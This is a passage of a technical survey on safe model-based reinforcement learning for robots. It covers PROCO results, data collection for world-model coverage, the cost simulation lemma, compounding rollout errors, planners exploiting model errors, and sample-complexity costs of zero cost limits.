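where $\hat T(s,a)$ is the set of next states that the models predict. The inner minimum assumes that the robot will choose its best action afterwards. The maximum over s′ assumes that the most alarming of the models is right. A violation thus raises the value of the state before it, then of the one before that, and so on back to the point where the robot could still have escaped. A state whose value is positive for every action counts as infeasible, and the policy learns to stay away from it.

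Xue and colleagues prove that this finds every infeasible state for γ close enough to 1, on two assumptions. The first is that a violation follows an infeasible state within some fixed number of steps, whatever the robot does. The second is that the models are calibrated, which here means that the true next state is among the predicted ones for every state and action. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which only requires error bounds to contain the truth at the stated rate. It also covers states and actions missing from the data, and by the two-worlds argument, the data cannot show whether the assumption holds there. All five models learned from the same recordings, so they could all predict that the grate will hold even if it won't.

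Xue and colleagues accept that such accuracy is rare. They also prove a weaker guarantee that allows for model error, and it gets looser as the error grows and as the violation lies more steps ahead. They therefore want a cautious cost function, which treats more states as unsafe. This brings the violation closer to the infeasible state, so the model doesn't have to predict as far.

#### How well PROCO works

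Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Twelve were navigation tasks for either Point, a simple robot with two controls, or a car. The other five were velocity tasks, in which a simulated animal or walking robot has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. The team divided each episode's cost by 10 and called a result safe if it was at most 1, which allows up to ten unsafe steps per episode.

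FISOR, an existing offline algorithm, averaged a scaled cost of 10.70 on the violation-free data and was safe on none of the 17 tasks. With PROCO added, it averaged 0.60 and was safe on 15 of them. Unsafe steps fell from about 107 to 6 per episode, though only two tasks had an average cost of 0.00. Average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 is the worst recorded episode and 1 the best. In the two Button tasks with the car, PROCO counted as safe but its reward was no higher than that of the worst recorded episode, so some of this safety came from doing very little.

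Most of the improvement seems to come from the description of the hazard. When Xue and colleagues removed the dynamics model and used the new cost function only to relabel the recorded data, the average cost was 1.27. Adding imagined violations roughly halved that. Without the checks on the cost function, the average was 1.45, so the checks mattered about as much as the imagined violations. Their importance weakens the claim that the method needs no violations, because the checks include the 100 unsafe examples.

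The imagined rollouts behind these results were only one step long. Longer ones had very different effects in the two groups of tasks. Averaging Xue and colleagues' figures for each group gives these scaled costs:

| Length of imagined rollouts | Point and Car tasks | Velocity tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 2 steps | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| 5 steps | 6.18 | 0.18 |

Without PROCO, FISOR's average in the navigation tasks was 11.82, so five-step rollouts undid about half of the benefit. In the velocity tasks they made almost no difference. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the accuracy of the model, since errors build up over a rollout and navigation is harder to predict. That explanation seems right, because in a velocity task the hazard is the robot's own speed, which the sensors measure at every step, so even safe recordings contain plenty of information about how it changes.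 In a navigation task, the model has to predict how distance readings to scattered obstacles will change as the robot turns.

Xue and colleagues also prove that adding PROCO won't make an algorithm underestimate danger in the recorded states, but the resulting policy isn't always safer. On the two-legged walker task, the average cost of LSPC, another offline algorithm, rose from 0.00 to 2.08 when they added PROCO. The method also can't handle hazards that the sensors don't detect, and it doesn't yet work from camera images, where compression is most likely to lose information about hazards.

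### Collecting data for wider coverage

The more obvious remedy is to collect the missing data, but it is hard to tell where the model is wrong without already having the right answer. A common solution is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ, on the theory that they differ most where data are scarce.

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) introduced WAKER, which uses disagreement to choose where the agent practises next. It usually picks the environments with the highest estimated error, but one time in five it picks at random. Rigter and colleagues then trained policies inside the finished world model, tested them in 100 random environments and averaged the ten worst scores. On a block-sorting task, this average was 0.71 with WAKER and 0.40 when the practice environments were chosen entirely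 at random. Practising only in the most complex environment gave 0.24, so the gain came from breadth as well as difficulty. WAKER also reduced the model's worst prediction errors. The sorting task was built on Safety Gym, but Rigter and colleagues measured only how well the agent did the task, not its cost.

More recently, Bateman and colleagues made this kind of collection much more efficient by seeking out actions whose consequences are scarce in the existing data. In a simulated manipulation task, they added 500 episodes collected this way to 3,000 expert demonstrations. The resulting model predicted the effect of commands on the robot's hand as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes.

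Hansen and Wang sent their agent wherever its world model seemed least reliable. Adding 50 of these trajectories for each of ten new tasks raised the average score from 0.276 to 0.325. Adding the same number of trajectories with random actions instead lowered it to 0.228, so more data doesn't always help. Expert recordings scored highest among the single automated sources, at 0.362, which matched human play. As Hansen and Wang point out, their test mainly measures accuracy near the route to the goal, so this result is limited evidence for using narrow data. A safety test would also have to measure accuracy in the states a robot reaches after something has gone wrong.

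A better-informed model does not necessarily make an agent crash less. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) rewarded their agent for visiting situations where its models disagreed, and discarded imagined rollouts in which the disagreement stayed unusually high. In the driving simulator CARLA, their agent drove 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3, but its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 against 2,449. If crash intensity is a total for the whole drive, the two agents crashed about equally hard per metre.

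Exploration on a physical robot is also risky, since the places where a model is least reliable may well be dangerous. *PlayWorld* (2026) avoids using the model's uncertainty to steer a real robot arm, partly because a signal that shifts as the model learns makes safety harder to monitor. Its robot instead tries widely varied behaviour while staying close to what its existing policy would do. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes the robot less likely to collect examples of rare accidents.

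*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) searches for errors inside the world model itself. People wearing virtual-reality headsets look for places where the model behaves wrongly, while a learning algorithm searches for policies that earn implausibly high rewards in it. This search cannot damage the real robot or its surroundings. To correct the errors, however, the researchers have to collect new data with the real robot in those situations, and they went through seven rounds of this for a humanoid robot.

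## How does a prediction error become real cost?

Wider data collection can make a world model's errors smaller and rarer but can't remove them all. The harm an error does depends on how often the policy encounters it and what happens afterwards. A robot can repeatedly mispredict the colour of a wall without hitting anything, while a single wrong prediction about a staircase can wreck the robot. The simulation lemma expresses this relationship as a formula, which applies to cost as well as reward.

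### The cost simulation lemma

Suppose the same policy π runs in both the real environment and the world model. For now, assume that the model's costs are correct for every state and action, and that its only errors are in predicting the next state. Let $T(s,a)$ be the real probability distribution over next states and $\hat T(s,a)$ the model's.

The real and predicted total costs can be compared through a series of runs, where run j takes its first j steps in the model and the rest in the real environment. Run 0 is entirely real, so its expected cost is $J_c(\pi)$. As j grows, the expected cost approaches the predicted cost, $J_c^{\text{model}}(\pi)$. The gap between real and predicted cost is the sum of the small changes in expected cost from each run to the next.

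Runs j and j + 1 differ in only one step. Both follow the model to the same state and choose the same action. Run j then draws its next state from reality and run j + 1 draws it from the model, after which both continue in reality. Their costs can differ only because they may land in states with different real future costs. Adding up these differences, with discounting, gives

$$J_c(\pi)-J_c^{\text{model}}(\pi)=\gamma\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s_t,a_t)}V_c(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T(s_t,a_t)}V_c(s')\Big]$$

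Here $V_c(s')$ is the real expected cost from state s′ onwards, the quantity that a cost critic tries to estimate. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, state the identity for reward and adapt it from *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018). Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive an upper bound on real cost from it. (Anyone checking their derivation should use the lemma in the main text, because the first line of the appendix proof has a stray factor of 1/(1 − γ).)

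The difference in brackets is the model's error at one step, measured in future cost instead of centimetres or pixels. If the model predicts the wrong place, but that place is as safe as the real one, the difference is zero. If the two places are the top and bottom of a staircase, the difference may be large even though they look similar to the camera. The difference is negative when the model overestimates a danger, so errors at different steps can cancel.

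The outer average is over the states that the policy visits in the model, so an error in a part of the floor that the policy never enters in the model contributes nothing. If the robot's real path departs from the path in the model, the formula counts the error at the point where they separate, and $V_c$ includes any cost the robot incurs from then on.

As Yu and colleagues point out, nobody can calculate the error exactly, because it depends on the unknown real future cost. But one can bound it. If each step costs between 0 and 1, no future can cost more than 1/(1 − γ). Let ε be the largest total variation distance between $T$ and $\hat T$ for any state and action, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The difference in brackets is then at most ε/(1 − γ), and adding it up over all steps brings in another factor of 1/(1 − γ):

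$$J_c(\pi)-J_c^{\text{model}}(\pi)\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 9,900 times ε. For this bound to guarantee a gap below 1, the model's probabilities would have to be right to within about 0.0001 everywhere.

In practice, the world model also has to learn the cost function. If its cost predictions are off by up to $\varepsilon_c$ per step, this adds at most $\varepsilon_c/(1-\gamma)$ to the gap, which has only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) finds the same pattern for rewards over a fixed number of steps: errors in the dynamics can produce a gap that grows with the square of the horizon, while errors in the reward predictor add up linearly. This is because a wrong next state can affect every later step, while a wrong cost or reward prediction affects only one.

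### A trap that is missing from the data

Suppose a robot works on a platform with a hidden trap. At each step it has a 0.001 chance of falling in, and once in, it can never get out. Every step in the trap has a cost of 1. A world model is trained on 1,000 recorded steps on the platform. The chance that none of them contains a fall is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. In that case, a model that estimates probabilities by counting would assign a fall zero probability.

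This model predicts 999 out of 1,000 steps correctly, and its total variation distance from the real environment is only 0.001. It predicts a total cost of zero.

The lemma gives the real cost. In the model the robot stays on the platform for ever, so every step contributes the same error. Being in the trap costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in total. If V is the real expected cost of starting on the platform, the error at each step is 0.001 × (100 − V). The discount weights add up to 99, so

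$$V=99\times0.001\times(100-V)$$

which gives V ≈ 9.0. Without discounting, the robot has a 63% chance of falling within 1,000 steps. An average episode of that length contains about 368 unsafe steps, nearly 15 times the usual benchmark limit of 25.

The bound above gives 9.9 for this example, slightly more than the true figure. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the best possible version. For a model with the right cost function, it is

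$$J_c(\pi)-J_c^{\text{model}}(\pi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

This comes to 9.0, exactly the gap in the example. The two match because the example has the same structure as the case Lobel and Parr use to prove that their bound can't be improved. In one environment the agent stays where it is, and in the other it has a small chance at each step of moving to a state it can never leave. This trap therefore produces the largest gap that a model error of 0.001 can cause at this discount factor. The case is realistic, since a robot that falls down a staircase or breaks a wheel is in much the same position.

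Recording 3,000 steps would reduce the chance of missing the trap from 37% to 5%. But if the trap were ten times rarer, it would take ten times as much data to get the chance down to 5%.

### How errors compound over a rollout

In the trap example, the model makes the same mistake at every step. Errors can also compound in an imagined rollout, because each prediction is the input to the next. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which trains a world model for flying drones, explains that after the first step the model starts from a state slightly off the true path, and the accumulated error shifts the input to every later prediction. Even a prediction with no error of its own would usually miss the true path, because it starts from the wrong state.

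How fast the error grows depends on how much the dynamics stretch small differences. Suppose two nearby states end up at most L times as far apart after one step, and each prediction adds an error of at most e. After H steps the error is at most

$$e\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{H-1})=e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a growth rate of this form. These are the largest possible errors in position if each step adds 1 cm:

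| Stretching factor L | After 15 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 (the error just adds up) | 15 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 32 cm | 11.6 m |

If the robot is going to hit a vase, a prediction error of 32 cm can easily make the model predict a comfortable miss. Small errors tend to shrink when a robot brakes to a halt and to grow when it clips something and spins. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists contact and abrupt changes in the dynamics among the causes of unreliable long rollouts. Harm is also most likely at these moments.

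Measured errors don't always grow this fast. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several world models over rollouts of increasing length. The error of one model, MoSim, started fairly low but then grew exponentially, perhaps because the model predicts each state only from the one before. The errors of three other models grew much less, possibly because these models gradually lose information about the particular situation and rely on the general dynamics they have learned. If so, their flatter error curves are less reassuring for safety than they look, since a model could lose the information about where a vase stood and still have a modest average error.

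Errors in probability have an upper limit, unlike errors in position. Lobel and Parr show that after t steps the real and predicted distributions still share at least (1 − ε)^t of their probability. With the trap, this is 37% after 1,000 steps. The classic bound in effect adds another ε at every step, so for the trap it would reach 2 after 2,000 steps, although total probability is only 1. The difference matters for poor models. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the classic bound allows a gap of 495 between real and predicted cost, although no policy can cost more than 100. Lobel and Parr's bound gives 83.

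The shared probability also limits how much a model can underestimate the chance of an inevitable accident. If a robot is sure to hit a wall in 20 steps, a model with ε = 0.05 could predict a chance of collision as low as 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the wall is one step away, the predicted chance can't be lower than 95%.

### Model exploitation

All of this holds for a single fixed policy. But a world-model agent compares many plans or policies and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, which makes the model's errors much more dangerous than one would expect from its average accuracy.

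Suppose a planner considers 500 plans. Fifty of them go round a danger zone, and the other 450 take a short cut through it and earn more reward. The model correctly predicts that the 50 plans are safe and that 441 of the short cuts are dangerous, but it wrongly predicts that the other nine short cuts are safe. The planner discards the 441 plans with predicted danger and picks the plan with the most reward from the remaining 59. That plan is always one of the nine dangerous short cuts, so the robot is certain to drive through the danger zone, even though the model is right about 98% of the plans.

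Searching more plans makes this worse. If the planner considers ten plans, nine of them shortcuts, the model has a 17% chance of missing the danger in at least one, assuming that its errors are independent. With 500 plans, the chance is over 99.9%. Overestimating the cost of safe plans doesn't compensate for these misses, because the planner discards those plans.

In model exploitation, optimisation selects behaviour because the model wrongly predicts a good outcome for it. In terms of the lemma, optimisation changes the path over which the errors are averaged and favours paths where the model underestimates cost.

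*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the effect in published world models. It used the ordinary cross-entropy method, which SafeDreamer's planner extends with a cost constraint. In each round, the method drew 300 sequences of actions and kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, which here measured how far the predicted outcome was from the goal. The experiment therefore tested whether plans succeed, not whether they are safe. In a task called Wall, the agent had to get through a door between two rooms. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in the simulator after every round.

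Plans succeeded in 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, but in only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed in 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In every case where Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans, the failing one had the lower predicted cost.

The model's predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones only about as well as chance, and the outcomes it predicted for failing plans looked just as realistic. Restricting the planner to the range of actions in the training data reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16%, because the failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

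The harm from exploitation varies, however. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems the planner had already solved; in the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The trouble on the Wall task came partly from training data in which the recorded positions disagreed with the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected positions succeeded 82% of the time. Without correcting the positions, Tian and colleagues reached 76% by training a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states and penalizing plans whose actions differed from the inferred ones. These results suggest that some of the errors planners exploit are specific and repairable.

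Another remedy is to retrain the model on what the planner gets wrong. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) observes that planners often propose action sequences unlike anything in the training data, where the model's errors are large. Its method corrects the planner's proposed trajectories and fine-tunes the model on the results. The drawback for safety is that someone has to find out what the bad plans really do. That is harmless in a simulator, but an agent that learns only from recorded data can't do it. Yu and colleagues consider exploitation especially worrying in that setting because no new experience will correct the model's mistakes.

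### Can a better model avoid exploitation?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models of an environment as exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that A scores higher than B in one model and lower than B in the other. If one of the models is reality, an agent that plans with the other may choose B when A is really better.

A model is trivial if every policy scores the same in it, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. The main theorem shows that any other pair of models is exploitable, provided that the set of policies contains some policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. The set of all policies that depend only on the current state meets this condition, and so does the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best.

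The theorem shows that if two models order any policies differently, they also rank some pair of nearly best policies in opposite orders. An optimiser makes its final comparisons among these policies. The result is stronger than the definition of non-equivalence, which would allow the models to differ only in ties, or only on policies that no sensible agent would use.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the score in one model and lowers it in the other, the policies before and after it are a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the two scores always rise and fall together there. The score is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behaviour in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere. The two models must then rank all policies in the same order.

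The reversed pair may differ by a negligible amount, so the paper also introduces a tolerance. The guarantee is then that no two policies exist whose order the models reverse by more than the tolerance, τ, in each of them. Let ε again be the largest total variation distance between the models, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee then holds as long as 1/(1 − γ) does not exceed

$$H=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1+\tau+\sqrt{(1-\tau)^2+4\tau/\varepsilon}\Big)$$

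The paper calls this limit the safe horizon. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards carry much weight. For the trap's model error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1, the safe horizon is about 10.6 steps, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.905. At that discount, a collision 50 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. The usual γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, almost ten times the safe horizon.

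Improving the model extends this horizon only slowly. The paper's approximate rule is that the effective horizon should stay below $\sqrt{\tau/\varepsilon}$, so planning ten times as far with the same tolerance requires a model a hundred times more accurate. Reducing the tolerance also shortens the horizon, which shrinks to a single step as the tolerance approaches zero.

The formula comes from Lobel and Parr's bound and is tight in the same sense, so one can't improve it without knowing more about the environment. But it describes the worst case, and a particular model may do far better. The theorems also cover only finite sets of states and actions. The paper leaves continuous environments and partially observable ones to future work, and most robots work in environments that are both.

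A more important limitation for safe reinforcement learning is that the theorems are about ranking policies by a single total. An agent with a fixed penalty weight λ does rank policies this way, by reward minus λ times cost, but a cost limit applies to the absolute level of cost. A model that predicts exactly half of every policy's real cost ranks the policies correctly by cost, yet a policy with a predicted cost of 2 has a real cost of 4 and breaks a limit of 2. Conversely, a model can reverse the order of two safe policies without causing the agent to break the limit. The theorems show that optimising against an imperfect model is generally unreliable, but not that every such agent will exceed its cost limit.

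### How far ahead should the agent look?

If errors grow with every step, one response is to keep imagined rollouts short, as SafeDreamer does. The survey *World Models* (2026) cites a bound on the gap between real and predicted return for short rollouts that start from real states. The bound grows in proportion to both the length of the rollout and the one-step error.

But a short rollout misses distant hazards. With γ = 0.99, the first 15 steps carry only 14% of the total discount weight. The planner that used the true simulator still had collisions, which suggests that even an exact model doesn't help with hazards beyond the end of the rollout.

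A cost critic is meant to fill this gap, but it adds its own error. In the trap example, with a 15-step rollout in the faulty model, a perfect critic would put the cost of being on the platform at 9.0. Discounted by 15 steps, this gives a prediction of about 7.7, which is still too low but gives clear warning. A critic trained on the model's imagined steps would never encounter a fall, so it would give 0, and the total prediction would stay at zero. The same would happen with a critic trained on the 1,000 real steps without a fall. A critic can predict the cost beyond the rollout only if it has learned from falls, and the model could have learned from those falls too.

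When a critic learns from imagined accidents, its reliability also depends on how far ahead the accident is, so Xue and colleagues' guarantee for infeasible states loosens as the violation gets further away. The critic is therefore least reliable for the hazards furthest beyond the rollout, which are the ones it is meant to detect.

Replanning at every step reduces the problem because each plan starts from a fresh observation, so earlier prediction errors don't carry over. This helps with errors that build up gradually, such as drift in the robot's predicted position, but not with the trap, which is missing from the model's predictions every time.

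The length at which rollouts become too long depends on the model and the task. PROCO's results got much worse with longer rollouts in navigation tasks but hardly changed in velocity tasks. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) found that long rollouts become usable with layer normalisation, which keeps the network's internal signals on a steady scale, and an ensemble of 100 models instead of the five common in earlier work. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), which trains robot-control models, got better policies from longer rollouts within the range it tested. This may be because longer rollouts more often reach the successful end of a task, which gives the policy something to learn from.

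These results show that good engineering can limit compounding errors over longer rollouts. But the robot-control result measures task success, and a policy can learn something useful from one imagined success even if many other rollouts are wrong. For safety, a rollout must include an accident whenever one would really happen. Longer rollouts reveal more distant hazards only if the model has learned to predict them.

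## Why is a limit of exactly zero harder than a small positive one?

A positive cost limit leaves room for error. If a model underestimates a robot's cost by 0.5 per episode, the robot can still meet a limit of 2 by aiming for a predicted cost of 1.5. With a limit of zero, the robot cannot aim lower, because no policy has a negative cost. Any harm the model fails to predict then breaks the limit, however slight or unlikely.

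### Zero depends on what is possible

Zero cost, as defined earlier, rules out every harmful outcome that has any chance of happening. Suppose a robot that takes a shortcut past a staircase falls with probability q, and a fall costs 100, so the expected cost is 100q. Under a limit of 2, the robot may take the shortcut as long as q is at most 2%, and it hardly matters whether q is zero or one in a million. Under a limit of zero, the robot may take it only if q is exactly zero, so even a one-in-a-million chance of falling rules it out.

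Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, state this for a damage signal that is either 0 or 1 at each step. The expected total damage is zero exactly when the probability of damage is zero at every step. A companion paper by the same team, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), calculates how much damage k(s,a) an agent must be prepared to accept if it takes action a in state s and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

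$$k(s,a)=\max_{s':\,T(s'\mid s,a)>0}\Big[d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k(s',a')\Big]$$

Here d is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 if it can't. The calculation starts with k = 0 everywhere and repeats until the values stop changing. An action can belong to a zero-cost policy only if its k is still zero at the end. The calculation uses only whether each probability T is above zero, so a one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as one with a 50% chance. A cost critic, by contrast, weights every possible next state by its probability.

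This makes zero cost sensitive to details that engineers normally ignore. For example, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the random disturbance at each step follows a bell curve, which is a standard choice. The tails of a bell curve never reach zero, so under this assumption the robot always has some chance of landing in a danger zone, wherever it is and whatever it does. If the disturbance has a standard deviation of 1 cm and the robot stands still 20 cm from the zone, the chance of landing in it at the next step is less than one in 10⁸⁸. Standing still there is safe for practical purposes, but a limit of zero rules it out, along with every other policy.

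### What finite data can rule out

A longer record makes a model less likely to miss a hazard such as the hidden trap, but no record is long enough to rule out every hazard. After n steps without an incident, there could still be a hazard with a probability of 1/(100n) per step, because such a hazard would stay out of the record 99% of the time. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* accordingly states that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the structure of the dynamics.

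One such assumption is a known minimum transition probability μ, so that every transition either is impossible or has a probability of at least μ. Castellano and colleagues use it to calculate how much data is enough. Their agent tries every action in every state N times and counts what happens. The chance that it misses a given outcome is at most (1 − μ)^N, which is less than e^(−μN). With S states and A actions, the agent sees every possible outcome with probability at least 1 − δ if

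$$N\ge\frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2S^2A}{\delta}$$

For 100 states, four actions, μ = 0.001 and δ = 5%, this comes to about 14,300 tries for each state-action pair, or 5.7 million in total.

A minimum probability is a natural assumption for a board game with dice, but much less so for a robot on a slippery floor, where the chance of sliding into a vase may shrink smoothly with distance. The agent can't confirm the assumption from its data either. If a harmful outcome has a probability of 0.0001, the agent has a 24% chance of never seeing it in 14,300 tries, and its data would then look the same as data from a safe environment.

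### What a clean test shows

The same arithmetic applies to testing a finished policy. Suppose a policy incurs some cost in a share p of its episodes. The chance that n independent episodes are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound on the share of episodes with cost |
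|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if all ten of SafeDreamer's evaluation episodes are clean, the policy could plausibly cause harm in a quarter of its episodes. If five separately trained policies each complete ten clean episodes, the 50 episodes give an upper bound of 6%, but only on the average harm rate of the five policies. One policy could still cause harm in 26% of its episodes if the other four never did.

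A test without violations also doesn't show how severe a violation would be. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the cost could be as high as 1,000, so without assumptions about severity, keeping the expected cost to at most 25 requires that at most 2.5% of episodes have a violation. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 119 episodes without violations. A limit of 2 takes about 1,500, and no number is enough for a limit of zero.

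The steps of an episode are not independent trials, because they share a layout and each one starts where the last one ended. Ten clean episodes of 1,000 steps therefore can't be treated as 10,000 clean trials, which would lower the bound on the failure rate from 26% per episode to 3/10,000 per step. Suppose a policy fails in one layout out of ten, where it spends 100 of the 1,000 steps in a danger zone, so that 1% of its steps overall are unsafe. If unsafe steps occurred independently, the probability of 10,000 clean steps in a row would be about 10⁻⁴⁴. The policy actually has a 35% chance of passing, because it passes whenever none of the ten episodes uses the bad layout.

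(The bound also fails if someone tests many policies and reports the one with the clean record. Among 20 policies that each cause harm in 26% of episodes, the chance that at least one passes a ten-episode test is 64%. The chosen policy needs a fresh test.)

### Learning with a limit of zero

A limit of zero also causes problems in training. SafeDreamer uses a limit of 2.0 in its vision tasks because its cost predictor can give safe plans a small positive cost. If it predicts a cost of 0.001 for each step across an empty floor, the planner scales this to 1 for a 1,000-step episode, which is within a limit of 2 but above a limit of zero. When no plan meets the limit, the planner ignores reward, and Huang and colleagues explain that planning could then become too conservative to converge.

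In effect, the limit of 2.0 leaves room for 0.002 of noise per step in the predicted cost. The planner treats this noise the same as real risk. A predicted cost of 0.002 might mean that the robot is safe and the predictor is slightly off, or that the robot has a 1 in 500 chance of hitting something.

In tasks with sensor readings instead of camera images, Huang and colleagues set the limit to zero. They calculated cost from the world model's reconstructed readings, without the cost predictor. This calculation can return exactly zero, for example when the reconstructed distance to every hazard is large enough, so safe plans can meet the limit. It removes the small false costs but not the model's mistakes. If the model places a vase 5 cm too far away, a plan that hits the vase may also get a predicted cost of exactly zero.

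The version of SafeDreamer that trains a policy on imagined rollouts could also work with a limit of zero on some vision tasks, although it needed more data. Small false costs only add to its penalty, because it doesn't have to find a plan that passes a check. Huang and colleagues also switched to comparing the limit with the sum of costs over the imagined steps instead of the average. Over 15 steps the sum is 15 times as large, and they found that using it brought the policy closer to zero cost.

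A safer policy also leaves fewer accidents in each training batch. In SafeDreamer, a batch has 64 sequences of 16 steps, or 1,024 steps. If the agent averages 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, a batch of recent experience contains about 26, but if it averages 0.4, most batches contain none. Huang and colleagues say that sparse costs make the cost critic hard to train. An agent with a limit of 25 has less of this problem because it can keep having accidents and still comply.

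### The missing slack

Many guarantees for constrained Markov decision processes rely on Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy with a cost strictly below the limit. The Slater constant ζ measures how far below the limit a policy can get:

$$\zeta=\max_\pi\big(b-J_c(\pi)\big)$$

If the limit is 25 and the robot can stand still at no cost, ζ is 25. If the limit is zero, ζ can't be positive.

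Slack matters because an agent that learns from data knows each policy's cost only approximately. To stay within the real limit b, it aims for a stricter limit b − Δ in its model, where Δ covers the estimation error. When b is zero, the stricter limit is negative and no policy can meet it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly assumes that some policy stays below the limit by a positive margin under every version of the dynamics consistent with prior knowledge.

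Slack also puts a ceiling on the Lagrange multiplier λ, the price on cost. At the right price λ*, no policy has a better combination of reward and cost than the best permitted policy. This includes the safest policy, $\pi_c$, which is below the limit by ζ:

$$J_r(\pi_c)+\lambda^*\zeta\le J_r(\pi^*)$$

If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, total reward can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the optimal penalty per unit of cost, λ*, is at most 1/((1 − γ)ζ). With γ = 0.99, this limits λ* to 4 when the slack ζ is 25, and to 10,000 when ζ is 0.01. With no slack, this argument gives no upper limit. If a short cut gains 1 unit of reward and has a one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 1, its expected reward outweighs its expected penalty whenever the penalty per unit of cost is below a million. Huang and colleagues note that earlier methods based on Lagrange multipliers often broke limits close to zero, or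 met them but couldn't complete the task.

#### How much data slack saves

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how the amount of data depends on slack. Their agent has a finite number of states and actions, and can sample the result of any action in any state from a simulator. It has to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best permitted one. (They write the constraint as a second reward that must be high enough, but one can turn a cost into such a reward by subtracting it from 1 at each step.)

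If the policy may exceed the limit by up to ε, the number of samples grows in proportion to

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. This is no more than the agent would need without any constraint. If the policy has to stay within the limit, the number becomes

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The strict version therefore takes 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) times as much data as the lenient one. The table shows this ratio for γ = 0.99, assuming that some policy has zero cost, so that the slack equals the limit:

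| Limit on discounted cost | Data for strict compliance, relative to lenient |
|---|---|
| 25 | 16 times |
| 2 | 2,500 times |
| 0.1 | 1 million times |
| 0 | no finite bound |

The agent needs the extra data to estimate cost more precisely. A small error in the estimated cost can make the best policy appear to break the limit. The agent then has to choose a safer policy, which can reduce reward by up to the error divided by (1 − γ)ζ. To keep this loss below ε, the error must stay below ε(1 − γ)ζ, and halving the error takes four times as many samples.

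Later work finds the same dependence on slack in other settings. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) consider an agent that has to reach each state by acting instead of querying a simulator. For episodes of H steps, it needs on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes to find a policy that stays within the limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has the factor 1/(ε²ζ²) for agents that maximize average reward per step. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) also assumes positive slack in the setting where no violations are allowed.

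Small slack increases the number of samples needed even when there is no reward to seek. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies limits on the probability of a bad outcome. It constructs problems in which every reward is zero, so the agent only has to find a safe policy. The number of samples needed still grows at least as fast as 1/ρ², where ρ is the slack, or the margin by which some policies satisfy the constraint.

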